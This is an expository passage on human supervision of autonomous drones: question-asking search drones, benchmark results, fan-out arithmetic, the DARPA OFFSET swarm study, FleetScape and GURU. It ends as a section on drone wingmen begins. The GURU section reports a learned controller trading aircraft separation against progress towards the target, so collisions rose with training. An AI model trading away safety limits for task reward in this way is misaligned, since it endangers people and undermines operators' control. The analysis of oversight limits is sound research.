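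Players in the airport simulator get feedback by seeing whether the intruder reaches the zone, but the interface doesn't explain why a drone turns. Operators at a real airport may wait years for an attack, so nearly all their feedback would have to come from simulated attacks.

Researchers could use the same simulator to make the missing comparison. They could replay identical attacks, some with decoys, against trained drones alone and against trained drones with an operator, then count how often the operator changes a loss to a win or a win to a loss. Cogment would need no major changes for this. El Moujtahid and colleagues say they designed the platform partly for testing human operators and trained agents together.

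## Search drones that interpret human intent and ask questions

In the airport simulator, a person could contribute steering skill but no knowledge of the scene. A search drone is often missing just one fact, such as whether the smoke ahead is safe to fly through or which of several boxes holds the medicine. Someone on the ground may know the answer without knowing how to fly. Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text or plans, let a drone ask for such a fact in ordinary words and use the reply. They also let people give orders in ordinary words, which is convenient but risky because the software can misinterpret an order, just as it can misinterpret a scene.

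### What the model decides and what the autopilot does

Even the fastest models in recent drone tests take about 0.6 seconds to choose an action, which is far too slow to keep an aircraft steady. Drone builders therefore leave stabilisation to conventional control software, and they usually leave route-following and obstacle checks to it as well. The model chooses where to look, where to go and when to end the search.

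The DroneCATS benchmark, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) presented in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, is a clear example of this division. At each step the model receives one camera frame, the user's instruction and its own last five actions. It returns one of four actions:

- Go: fly a given number of metres towards a point in the picture.
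- Rotate: turn on the spot by up to 90 degrees.
- Think: hold position and work through a short plan, for example when several objects could be the target.
- Finished: hold position and declare arrival.

A rule-based controller converts the chosen point and distance into a position in space, and the flight software takes the drone there.

SimpleUAV, the search system in *A Simple Yet Effective Agent for Open-World Aerial Object Search* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), relies more on conventional software. It queries the model twice per step. The first query contains only the current pictures from four cameras, so that earlier guesses can't influence which objects the model lists as possible targets. The second adds the search history and asks for the next move. Before each short movement, separate software uses depth measurements to check the drone's path for obstacles. If it finds one,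 the drone halts without waiting for the model.

In simulated searches limited to 40 decisions, removing this check raised the collision rate from 10 to 61 per cent and cut the success rate from 33 to 27 per cent. Even with the check, the 10 per cent collision rate would be unacceptable near people.

### When a question is worth asking

When a drone meets something its software can't interpret, the usual fallback is a takeover. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, object that the person may understand the scene well and still be a poor pilot. Their drone, presented in March 2026, asks yes/no questions and continues to fly itself. The method is called MINT, short for Minimal Information Neuro-Symbolic Tree, and works as follows:

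1. A vision-language model identifies the objects in view and records their colour, shape and type on a map. If nothing is unclear, A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, plans the flight.
2. The software flags two kinds of unknown. An obstacle is ambiguous if the camera can't establish a property that matters, such as whether smoke is passable. A target is ambiguous if several objects fit the instruction.
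3. For each unknown, the software makes one copy of the map per hypothesis (smoke passable, smoke impassable) and plans a route on each. These copies are the branches of the tree.
4. It compares the branches. If the unknown makes no real difference to the plan, the drone carries on without asking.
5. Otherwise a language model writes the yes/no question that should remove the most uncertainty, and the drone asks it aloud.
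6. The software deletes every branch that contradicts the answer, updates the map and plans the final route. If another important unknown remains, it asks again.

For obstacles, the test in step 4 compares the cost *C* of the two routes and the distance *d* between them. The drone asks nothing if

|*C*(safe) − *C*(danger)| ≤ δ₁ and *d*(safe, danger) ≤ δ₂,

where the designers choose the thresholds δ₁ and δ₂. For targets, the software calculates the entropy of the possible choices, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that each object is the right one. Two equally likely boxes give an entropy of 1 bit, which calls for a question. If one box has a probability of 95 per cent, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the drone may simply take it.

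The drone can also use entropy to choose which question to ask. Four equally likely boxes have 2 bits of entropy. If two of them are red, "Is it a red one?" removes 1 bit whatever the answer. "Is it the small red one?" removes only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is probably no, which leaves three boxes.

### A worked example: smoke on the route

Suppose a drone is carrying medicine to an injured person in a warehouse. The route through a patch of smoke takes 30 seconds and the route around it takes 75. If the designers set δ₁ at 10 seconds, the 45-second difference is large enough to justify a question. A second patch of smoke in a far corner doesn't affect the route under either hypothesis, so the drone doesn't ask about it.

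The test ignores how likely the smoke is to be safe and how long an answer takes. Let *p* be the probability that the smoke is safe, and suppose that asking takes 15 seconds while the drone hovers. The average time with a question is then

15 + 30*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 90 − 45*p* seconds.

The detour always takes 75 seconds, so asking saves time only if *p* is above one third. Asking takes 67.5 seconds on average at *p* = 0.5, but 81 seconds at *p* = 0.2, when the drone should go around instead. The MINT test would trigger a question in both cases. Flying straight through would be quickest if the smoke were safe, but the drone would have a 50% chance of entering dangerous smoke at *p* = 0.5 and an 80% chance at *p* = 0.2.

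It may be even better for the drone to start the detour while it asks, and turn back if the operator quickly approves the shortcut. That way, it would also have something safe to do if nobody replied. Drone Response at least returns the decision to the drone after a waiting period, but Fang and colleagues describe no time limit or default action.

### Results in simulation and in flight

Fang and colleagues tested the method in a burning warehouse built in Nvidia's Isaac simulator. Each mission had two unknowns, a patch of smoke and a closed room that might hold a second victim. The researchers moved both around so that they affected the best route in only some missions. They then flew a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in 20 trials with a different task: "Pick up the medicine from the box and bring it to the injured person." There were several boxes, and the drone could ask, for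 example, whether to take the red one.

| Setting | Method | Success | Questions per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Never asks | 77% | 0 |
| Simulation | Asks about every unknown | 100% | 2.0 |
| Simulation | MINT | 100% | 1.4 |
| Real flight | Never asks | 35% | 0 |
| Real flight | MINT | 100% | Not reported |

MINT asked 30 per cent fewer questions than the exhaustive method and succeeded at least as often. The saving was only 0.6 questions per mission, and it depends on how often the researchers placed the smoke or the room where it didn't matter. The method could spare the operator many more interruptions in a building with twenty unknowns, but this hasn't been tested.

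The real flights are good evidence that the drone can hold a spoken exchange and act on it, but weaker evidence for its method of choosing questions. The instruction didn't identify the box, so a drone that couldn't ask had to guess, and its 35 per cent success rate is about what guessing among three boxes would achieve. The flights didn't test the drone in smoke or compare it with one that always asked. Twenty successes in a row are encouraging, but a system that fails one time in ten would still have a run of twenty successes about 12 per cent of the time.

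Fang and colleagues write that the exchange felt natural to the operators, but report no measure of workload. They report about 20.7 seconds from the start to the completion of planned trajectories, but do not say how much of that time was spent on questions.

A companion paper, *MINT* by Fang, Imani and Lan (2026), applies the idea to software that learns by reinforcement. The software asks when uncertainty about the scene could change its choice of action, which it tests with

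*g* ≤ λσ.

Here *g* is the gap in expected reward between the best action and the next best, σ is the uncertainty in the best action's value, and λ is a constant. When the gap is wide, the same action is best whatever the answer. In a version of Pac-Man with unfamiliar objects, this method scored 435 points with 6.8 questions per game. A method that asked an expert what to do whenever it was uncertain scored 422 points with 27.1 questions per game.

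In a simulated rescue, a version with a fixed question tree reached the main target in all runs and a hidden one in 95 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model, planning without questions, reached the main target in 93 per cent of runs and the hidden one in 9 per cent. But Fang, Imani and Lan had the questions answered by another language model that had complete information about the scene. A real operator may not know whether smoke is toxic. If she guesses wrong, the software deletes the correct branch and plans as if the answer were certain. Accepting "I don't know" would help, because the software could then keep both branches and take the safer route.

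### Orders by voice, gesture and button

An operator's order to a drone can also be ambiguous. When the two face each other, the operator's right is the drone's left. Nelson and colleagues, whose July 2026 model checks each command for safety before the drone obeys, remove this ambiguity by pairing one operator with one drone. The operator sends a pairing request with her position, the drone turns to face her and confirms, and from then on "go right" means her right.

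The software then has to work out which of a small set of moves she wants. Its speech recogniser matches her words only against a fixed list of phrases, and the software discards anything that matches none of them. Different phrases can produce the same move, such as "fly backwards" and "go back". The software checks for "stop" before it checks for a direction, so a sentence containing both stops the drone.

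A command can also be clear but unsafe, like the earlier one to move towards a steep slope. The software shortens or rejects such commands. If the software has to stop a move halfway, the drone hovers, then returns to its starting point, or "anchor", when it is safe.

Discarding unclear speech prevents accidental movements, but it can also make the drone ignore a warning. "Watch out for the wire" has no effect because it isn't on the list. The prototype also doesn't ask what the person meant. Fang and colleagues' method could supply a suitable question, such as "Do you want me to stop?"

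The drone must stay within a sphere around its anchor, for example with a radius of 5 metres, but the anchor moves with each new command, so a series of commands can take the drone beyond the original sphere. Ten orders to go left by a metre could take it 10 metres, although every move would still have to pass the safety checks.

Gestures are the least developed of the three inputs. The prototype used the general-purpose model GPT-5.0 to recognise them in video, at close range and in good conditions. It recognised the gesture for a turn but didn't carry out the turn, because "left" becomes ambiguous again once the drone no longer faces the operator.

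### Inferring what a searcher intends

Operators could give fewer orders if the drone's software could work out what they were trying to do. In *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues describe a platform they built in September 2026 to collect the data this would need. An operator directs one simulated drone and one simulated ground robot in a search for survivors. The platform records the operator's camera choices, automation changes and steering commands, along with the state of both machines. The simulation runs on ArduPilot, autopilot software that also flies real drones, so moving to hardware later should be easier.

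The researchers sort what the operator perceives, decides and does into six levels. The top levels cover why she acts, including how she understands the situation and what she wants to achieve. The middle levels cover trade-offs, such as speed against safety, and standard plans, such as a search pattern. The lowest levels cover how she carries out the plan, down to braking and steering.

In their example, the operator finds a survivor through the ground robot's camera and drives the robot towards them. Debris blocks the way, so she backs off. To save time, she chooses another route without calling the drone. After examining the debris on camera, she puts stability before speed and steers around it. If software detected this change of priority, it could send the drone ahead to look for more debris without waiting for an order.

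The platform doesn't yet make such inferences. Prem Maben and colleagues plan to use Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible intention and updates it after every action. Suppose the initial probabilities that the operator wants to inspect the debris or avoid it are both 50 per cent. If people back off 80 per cent of the time when they want to avoid debris and 40 per cent of the time when they want to inspect it, backing off raises the probability of avoidance to 67 per cent. The operator's intention is still uncertain enough to justify a question before the drone flies anywhere.

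Those percentages will be hard to get. A log can record that the operator didn't call the drone, but not whether she was trying to save time, forgot about it, or didn't trust it. The paper illustrates one mission and reports no success rates, so it proposes a way to study intentions but doesn't show that a drone can infer them.

### How well current models search

*BEDI* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first broad tests of general-purpose models on drone tasks. It uses questions about real aerial photographs and three simulated missions to test how well models recognise objects, judge positions, control motion, use tools and plan. The missions tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and QwenVL-Max. GPT-4o scored highest at delivering cargo to a ship (60.2 out of 100) and at fighting a fire in a building (57.2). All four models scored below 40 at following a moving car. These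 models are now dated, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

BEDI's scores are also easy to misread as success rates, because they combine the accuracy of a model's perception and decisions with a bonus for using few steps. Under this formula, a flawless cargo delivery in about five steps, the number the researchers consider optimal, would score only about 84. A more lasting result is that models that did well at one stage didn't necessarily do well at a whole mission. Claude 3.5 scored 71.9 when it only had to put out a fire, but 12.3 when it also had to plan the mission and find the fire.

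Newer benchmarks score success directly. *AerialDojo-200K* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated scenes, including earthquakes, floods and explosions. To succeed, a drone must find a described object and stop within 3 metres of a viewpoint beside it, without any collision. UAV-ON, a 2025 benchmark, allows 20 metres. The table shows results from Hao and colleagues (November 2026) and Park and colleagues (September 2026).

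| Benchmark | Model and software | Success |
|---|---|---|
| AerialDojo-200K, shortest routes | Claude Opus 5 | 3.2% |
| AerialDojo-200K, shortest routes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| AerialDojo-200K, shortest routes | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.4% |
| AerialDojo-200K, shortest routes | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with SimpleUAV | 12.0% |
| UAV-ON | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with SimpleUAV | 41.6% |
| DroneCATS, one drone | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.4% |
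| DroneCATS, one drone | Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 57.5% |
| DroneCATS, one drone | GPT-5 | 55.0% |
| DroneCATS, one drone | Claude Opus 5 | 46.2% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeds in 3 per cent of searches on the AerialDojo benchmark and 46 per cent on DroneCATS. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is how the model controls the drone. In AerialDojo it chooses from a fixed list of short moves and turns, while in DroneCATS it can point at a place in the picture. When Hao and colleagues replaced pointing with fixed moves in SimpleUAV, its success rate on a third benchmark, UAV-ON, fell from 33 to 17 per cent.

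The software around a model can matter more than the model. Using the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, AerialDojo's standard software succeeded in 6.3 per cent of searches on the UAV-ON benchmark, while SimpleUAV succeeded in 38.7 per cent. A benchmark score therefore measures the whole system, so a rescue service can't use it to predict how well the model would do in a different drone.

None of these simulated searches lets the drone ask a person for help, so they don't measure how a team would perform. DroneCATS also counts a run as a success if any of the drone's declarations of arrival is correct, even if an earlier one was wrong. In a real rescue, that earlier mistake could send a crew to the wrong building.

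### Confident mistakes

A drone that asks questions only when its software measures high uncertainty has no protection against a confident mistake. If the model assigns 95 per cent probability to the wrong box, the entropy is low and the drone selects that box without asking. The "think" action in DroneCATS has the same weakness because the model has to choose to use it.

Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to the likely outcome. In *Multimodal AI for UAV* (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Košice flew a small drone around chairs in a laboratory. GPT-4.1-nano proposed each avoidance manoeuvre with an explanation and a confidence score, and a person approved or rejected it. The drone reached its target in seven of ten flights with one chair and five of ten with several. Over the first ten flights, the model's confidence had almost no correlation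 with the researchers' ratings of the likely outcome (*r* = 0.14). Ten flights are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they give no reason to rely on the score.

Human approval didn't solve the problem either. With one chair, the researchers approved nine of the ten proposals, but three flights failed, so at least two failed after a person had approved the plan. Some failures came from misaligned coordinates or late detection of the chair, which nobody could have noticed in a proposal. But a reviewer could have noticed that one of the model's explanations recommended moving left while rating the left side as high risk. Software could catch such contradictions and reject the plan before a busy operator sees it.

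Checks that don't depend on the model's confidence are more promising. SimpleUAV allows the drone to stop only if the target is in the current view, the model has confirmed the match, and a depth measurement shows the target is close enough. In one search for a cream-coloured limousine, the drone approached a white vehicle, saw its long body from above, and confirmed the match only after a closer look at its colour and trim. The model can still confirm the wrong car, but it can't do so from memory or from far away. In a rescue, it would be sensible for a person to confirm the match as well before a crew sets out, however confident the model is.

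### Delay

A correct decision can come too late when the target is moving. In DroneCATS, Gemini 3.7 Flash took 3.5 seconds per step, in which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 5 metres. GPT-5 took 1.4 seconds, in which the same person covers about 2 metres. Gemini did much better with visible, stationary targets (87.5 against 55 per cent), but GPT-5 did better when the target was moving and initially out of view (65 against 47.5 per cent). Park and colleagues attribute the reversal to speed, which is plausible, although the models also differ in other ways.

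Individual delays can also be much longer than the average. In the Košice flights, the model took 2.11 seconds on average to respond to an obstacle but once took 6.44 seconds, possibly because of the network connection to the remote server. The drone's separate obstacle detection could stop it safely only at speeds up to about 0.6 metres per second for stationary objects and 0.35 for moving ones, both well below walking pace.

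One remedy is a smaller, faster model. Park and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on drone actions derived from public images with depth data. It took 0.6 seconds per step, and training raised its success rate in simulation from 0 to 31 per cent. On a real drone, where delay mattered more, it outperformed the large models. This result favours training for the task, but a model that fails in more than two thirds of simulated runs still needs human supervision.

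A faster model doesn't shorten the wait for a person's answer. A drone can reasonably hover while an operator decides about a patch of smoke, provided the battery lasts, but if it hovers over a river, the current may carry a swimmer away before the answer arrives.

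## One person supervising a drone swarm

A search drone that hovers until its operator answers a question delays its own search and takes up some of her time. She can deal with only one drone at a time, so there is a limit to how many she can supervise.

### The arithmetic of attention

Researchers estimate this limit from two durations. Neglect time is how long a drone goes on performing acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long one intervention takes, including the time the operator needs to work out what is wrong. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two into "fan-out", an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

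fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. The fan-out is (90 + 15) / 15 = 7. While the first drone searches unattended, the operator has time to help six others for 15 seconds each before the first needs help again.

Few operators could keep to such a schedule. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Their version is

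fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With 15 seconds of waiting per intervention, the estimate falls to 90 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 4. This correction is fairly crude because the operator is helping another drone while one queues, so the formula counts some of the same seconds twice. But when a drone waits because she hasn't noticed its problem, that time really is lost. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not an exact prediction.

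The original estimate of seven also leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each drone in the example takes up a seventh of the operator's time, so four drones keep her busy 57 per cent of the time and five keep her busy 71 per cent, which again makes four about the most she should have.

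Both formulas assume that the drones are alike and independent. The original formula also assumes that their requests for help arrive one at a time. But a gust of wind or a loss of satellite positioning can affect every drone at once, and if all seven need help together, the last one waits 90 seconds.

Neglect time (how long a robot can be left to work alone) and interaction time (how long the operator spends directing it) both vary. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens its neglect time. Interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember about each. Designers can lengthen neglect time by making a robot slower, but this doesn't help when the robot needs to arrive quickly. Extra robots also stop helping once the task has enough of them. For example, two targets need at most two robots,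 and robots that start in a crowded corner block each other.

For a large swarm, the most important assumption is that every drone needs its own intervention. If each intervention took 15 seconds, a fan-out of 100 would require a neglect time of 99 × 15 = 1,485 seconds, or almost 25 minutes, which is longer than many small drones can fly. One person can therefore supervise 100 drones only by dealing with many of them at once.

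### Tactics instead of individual commands

DARPA, the US military's research agency, explored this in its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which developed large mixed swarms of air and ground robots for use in cities. One team, CCAST, designed its system to let a single operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose developers set out to learn whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

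CCAST's operator, called the swarm commander, gives orders as "tactics", such as surveying a building or forming a cordon. Julie Adams, a member of the team, compares this to a quarterback in American football who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it, as Oregon State University reports. A survey of a building works roughly like this:

1. The commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset, points to the building on a miniature three-dimensional map and selects the survey tactic.
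2. A central program, the dispatcher, chooses nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. It needs drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each drone plans its own route, flies over the rooftops to the building and descends to search.
4. If a drone's battery runs low, another can take over its part of the task.
5. The drones fly back to the launch area when they finish, while ground robots wait where they are for a new assignment.

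Before a mission, the team also writes a plan that groups many tactics into several phases. The commander starts each phase with a signal, so one action can send out dozens of vehicles. The vehicles usually gather information in the first phase and act on it in later ones.

Commanding drones as a group changes the fan-out calculation because one intervention serves the whole group. If a 15-second order keeps ten drones usefully occupied for 90 seconds, an operator who could manage seven single drones could in theory manage seven groups, or 70 drones. The commander can still choose individual vehicles for a tactic, but then loses this advantage.

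### The 100-robot field study

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on CCAST's commanders during the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. The researchers obtained workload data from 12 shifts. In eight of these, the commander worked in a building at an army training site, without a direct view of the swarm. Rain forced the team to run the other four in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles.

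A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used these recordings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking load. The researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker into the headset, so they estimated visual load with an average from a model of someone supervising a single simulated aircraft. Every five seconds, their algorithm combined the five estimates into a score from 0 to 100, and they counted 60 or more as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes.

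Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range. That is about 3 per cent, or 31 minutes in total, spread over eight of the 12 shifts. None of the estimates indicated too little work.

Some periods were harder than the average suggests. On a day when DARPA had invited distinguished visitors, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles immediately and keep as many as possible moving. During the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the workload estimates were in the overload range. Drones and ground robots blocked each other near the launch area, and the commander, who usually waited for vehicles to resolve such conflicts themselves, issued extra tactics to free them. The highest workload estimate of the exercise came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action by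 the simulated enemy.

The longest period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue tactics through a malfunctioning system. One commander recalled that "we were flying blind" during another shift, when position data arrived at least half a minute late.

Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles increased their workload. This was especially stressful when real and simulated drones were mixed, because the dispatcher would assign either kind, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety staff in the launch area. One commander felt "red lined" when he had to keep selecting vehicles by hand because he couldn't trust the automatic choice. The limit that fan-out describes therefore applied again whenever the commander had to think about single drones.

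Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", and the study does show that a highly trained person can direct a very large swarm outdoors for hours. However, the 103 different vehicles that the commander deployed on the visitors' day were counted over the whole shift, and the fleet included 30 simulated ones. On the following day, more than 100 vehicles did have tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated. Many other people also helped run the swarm by watching for safety hazards, changing batteries and relaying messages.

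The 3 per cent figure could also be too low or too high. Visual load was a constant in the calculation, so searching the display harder could not raise the score, although one commander considered visual load the largest part of the job. On the other hand, stress probably inflated some scores. The algorithm gave one commander a very high physical load when he was barely exerting himself. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the algorithm. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

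Workload doesn't show what the commander missed. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but don't report how many hazards or stranded vehicles went unnoticed, or for how long. The swarm's recognition task was also unusually easy, because printed square markers stood for enemies, explosives and clues, and the software could identify them reliably. Adams and colleagues expect that a system with more recognition errors might demand more from its commander.

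In the final shift, both commanders worked at the same time, each supervising part of the site. Only one wore working sensors, and they showed no overload. He said the arrangement had reduced his workload, but the other commander felt their own had increased, partly because the two had to tell each other what they were doing near the boundary between their areas.

### FleetScape

A more recent experiment, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), tested people's awareness directly, using a mixed-reality display that places a miniature three-dimensional city in front of the operator while the real room stays visible. Small models show each drone's position, and coloured layers show its route, the surfaces it has inspected and the boundaries it should not cross. The operator can zoom in on one drone and steer it by hand or change its route while the others continue by themselves, then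 zoom out again.

Six experienced drone pilots took part in the main study, which used a simulator. Each supervised fleets of five, ten and 15 drones inspecting five buildings, in seven-minute sessions whose order varied. Xu and colleagues paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as which drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

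| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Before the study, Xu and colleagues had estimated a fan-out of 10.6. They used a version of Olsen and Wood's formula in *Fan-out* that divides the average time between a drone's requests by the interaction time. Each simulated drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and an average intervention took 24.8 seconds. Ten drones would therefore keep a pilot busy 94 per cent of the time, and the 70 per cent rule would allow only seven.

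Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can manage five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. For safety, the evidence supports the lower end of that range much better, because most of the loss in safety awareness had already occurred at ten drones. Some of that loss may reflect harder questions, since larger fleets had more drones to track and more positioning failures. The scores are also imprecise because there were only six pilots. Still, most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for actual flights, and one said of larger fleets that "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator."

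The fall in output per drone is weaker evidence of a human limit than it seems, because the buildings had only 532 inspection points. If each point counted once, 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5 points each, and they averaged 32.1, about 90 per cent of that maximum. This is the saturation that Olsen and Goodrich warned about. The fleet of 15 still covered 26 per cent more points than the fleet of ten. An organisation that judged the system only by its output would therefore choose the largest fleet, even though the pilots supervising it knew less about which drones were in trouble.

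The study didn't compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so it can't show how much the three-dimensional display helped.

### GURU's simulated aircraft teams

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) aim for much larger teams by placing several layers of software between the person and the aircraft. A planning layer chooses a course of action, such as approaching from the left. A faster layer turns this into short movements, and a third carries them out and reports deviations. Fixed rules reject some options, for example when too few aircraft are still active, and can force the team to use a fallback. The person is supposed to set goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions.

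Grosvenor and colleagues tested the software on 200 simulated aircraft in scenarios that included radio jamming and lost satellite signals, but they report no human participants. The program supplied the goals and courses that an operator might have chosen.

A mission counted as successful if at least half of a team's aircraft reached the target area. An early version of the learned controller succeeded in none of 256 new scenarios, and the fully trained version succeeded in 48 per cent. In a separate comparison, further training raised the success rate from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share of scenarios with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

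This happened because the software treated the distance between aircraft as one factor among several and could trade it against progress towards the target. Elsewhere, Grosvenor and colleagues argue that learned software should propose actions and that independent checks should enforce hard limits on them. They acknowledge that this application doesn't yet enforce such limits on the distance between aircraft. Their results show that layered software can coordinate many simulated aircraft, but they didn't test whether one person could supervise them or would notice the missions heading for a collision.

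### Does autonomy remove the limit?

In principle, better autonomy could remove the limit. As drones need less help, neglect time grows, and so does fan-out. One pilot in Orlando already oversaw 500 drones on prepared paths, and in the simulated airport attack, algorithms directed 50 defenders, which no person could have steered individually. On this view, the US rule that one person may fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver reflects old technology.

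A larger swarm can cancel the gain from more reliable drones. Suppose each drone needs human help once in ten flight hours. An operator with ten drones then faces about one problem an hour. If problems become ten times rarer but she has to supervise 100 drones, she still faces about one an hour. She also has to find it among 100 drones instead of ten, and she has had less practice with each drone.

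Cummings and Mitchell provide the best evidence that people do overlook such problems. In their experiment, twelve people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Different participants had different levels of automation, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

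Most of the drones' waiting time was due to the operator not noticing a problem, which accounted for 63 per cent of it in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Some participants left a drone circling after it should have attacked its target, and others let one fly into a dangerous area. Including all the waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out in the busier sessions by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation.

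Adding computer advice could worsen performance. One version of the display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes, but following a suggestion sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of their drones, which waited longer in queues than the drones of people who saw the same timeline without suggestions.

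Each level of automation had only three participants, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred lost awareness from inactivity while a drone had a problem, but some of that time may have been spent thinking without touching the mouse. Thinking time probably doesn't explain all of such a large share, though.

Supervisors may also approve the software's proposals without really checking them. Cummings and Mitchell discuss this danger but didn't measure how often participants allowed a wrong action. The earlier results on people misled by an AI's wrong answers suggest the danger is real.

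The OFFSET commanders are a more encouraging example. They knew that the dispatcher might launch a real drone beside the safety staff, so they selected vehicles themselves instead of accepting its automatic choices. But they had built the system and knew its weaknesses, whereas a newcomer might have accepted those choices. Selecting vehicles by hand was also one of the tasks that overloaded them.

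### Management by exception

The usual answer to these problems is management by exception, a human-on-the-loop arrangement in which the operator steps in only to handle unusual events or veto a planned action. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the version with the 30-second veto had the smallest fall in estimated capacity, though waiting still reduced it by 36 per cent. In the busier sessions, its users also lost less time to unnoticed problems than those who received suggestions.

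The pilots in the FleetScape study adopted a similar approach without being told to. With five drones, they improved routes and sent drones to smaller buildings first, but with 15 they left most of the flying to the autopilot and responded to warnings. One pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of the drones' spread, their progress, audio warnings and batteries. This approach let the pilots keep a large fleet working, but they knew less about individual drones than they had with five.

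Vetoes work less well when several proposals arrive together. If an operator needs 15 seconds to judge a proposed action, she can examine only two within a 30-second veto window. When three drones propose actions at the same moment, the third goes ahead unexamined, and it would look the same in a log as an action she had considered and accepted. Software could avoid this by spacing out the proposals, or by making the more dangerous actions wait for explicit approval.

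Better alerts can help the operator find the right drone sooner. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual alerts, vibration, and both together for people monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles. Vibration improved situation awareness, with or without the visual alert, and didn't increase workload. This is useful because a supervisor is usually already looking at something else. However, the study measured awareness with a questionnaire about how aware people felt, which is weaker evidence than catching more hazards. Xu and colleagues also suggest prioritizing a drone with both a low battery and no satellite position over one with a single minor fault.

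These remedies work best when problems are separate and the software detects them, and they offer much less protection when a whole swarm gets into trouble. During one OFFSET shift, with gusts of 28 miles per hour, an older type of drone began falling out of the sky almost as soon as the mission started. The commander's display wasn't receiving position data, and team members were asking for the drones to come back. The commander couldn't begin recalling them until about six minutes after launch, and a better alert or closer attention couldn't have got the order through sooner.

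When several drones fail at once, safety depends on what they do without an order. FleetScape's simulated drones can hold their position or return home after a critical fault, which gives the operator time, although a real drone may be unable to do either in strong wind. The size of a swarm should therefore depend on how many drones can fail together without hurting anyone before the supervisor can act, which can't be determined from a fan-out estimate based on average conditions.

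## Fighter pilots commanding drone wingmen

A fighter pilot who directs drones also has to fly her own aircraft, possibly while under attack, so she can't give the drones her full attention as a swarm supervisor on the ground can. The US Air Force intends to put pilots in this position with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), armed jet drones that fly with crewed fighters. The pilot is both the drones' operator, because she gives them tasks, and their field teammate, because she shares their airspace and danger.

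Early in the programme, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power research organisation, argued in a 2022 paper that teaming had to be part of the design from the beginning. Losey (2022) reported in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* that Penney expected the drones' success to depend mainly on how well they worked with humans, more than on their weapons or sensors. She also wanted operators involved early in development. The Air Force has since set up an Experimental Operations Unit, whose members work with the software's developers almost daily.

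### What the pilot orders and what the software decides

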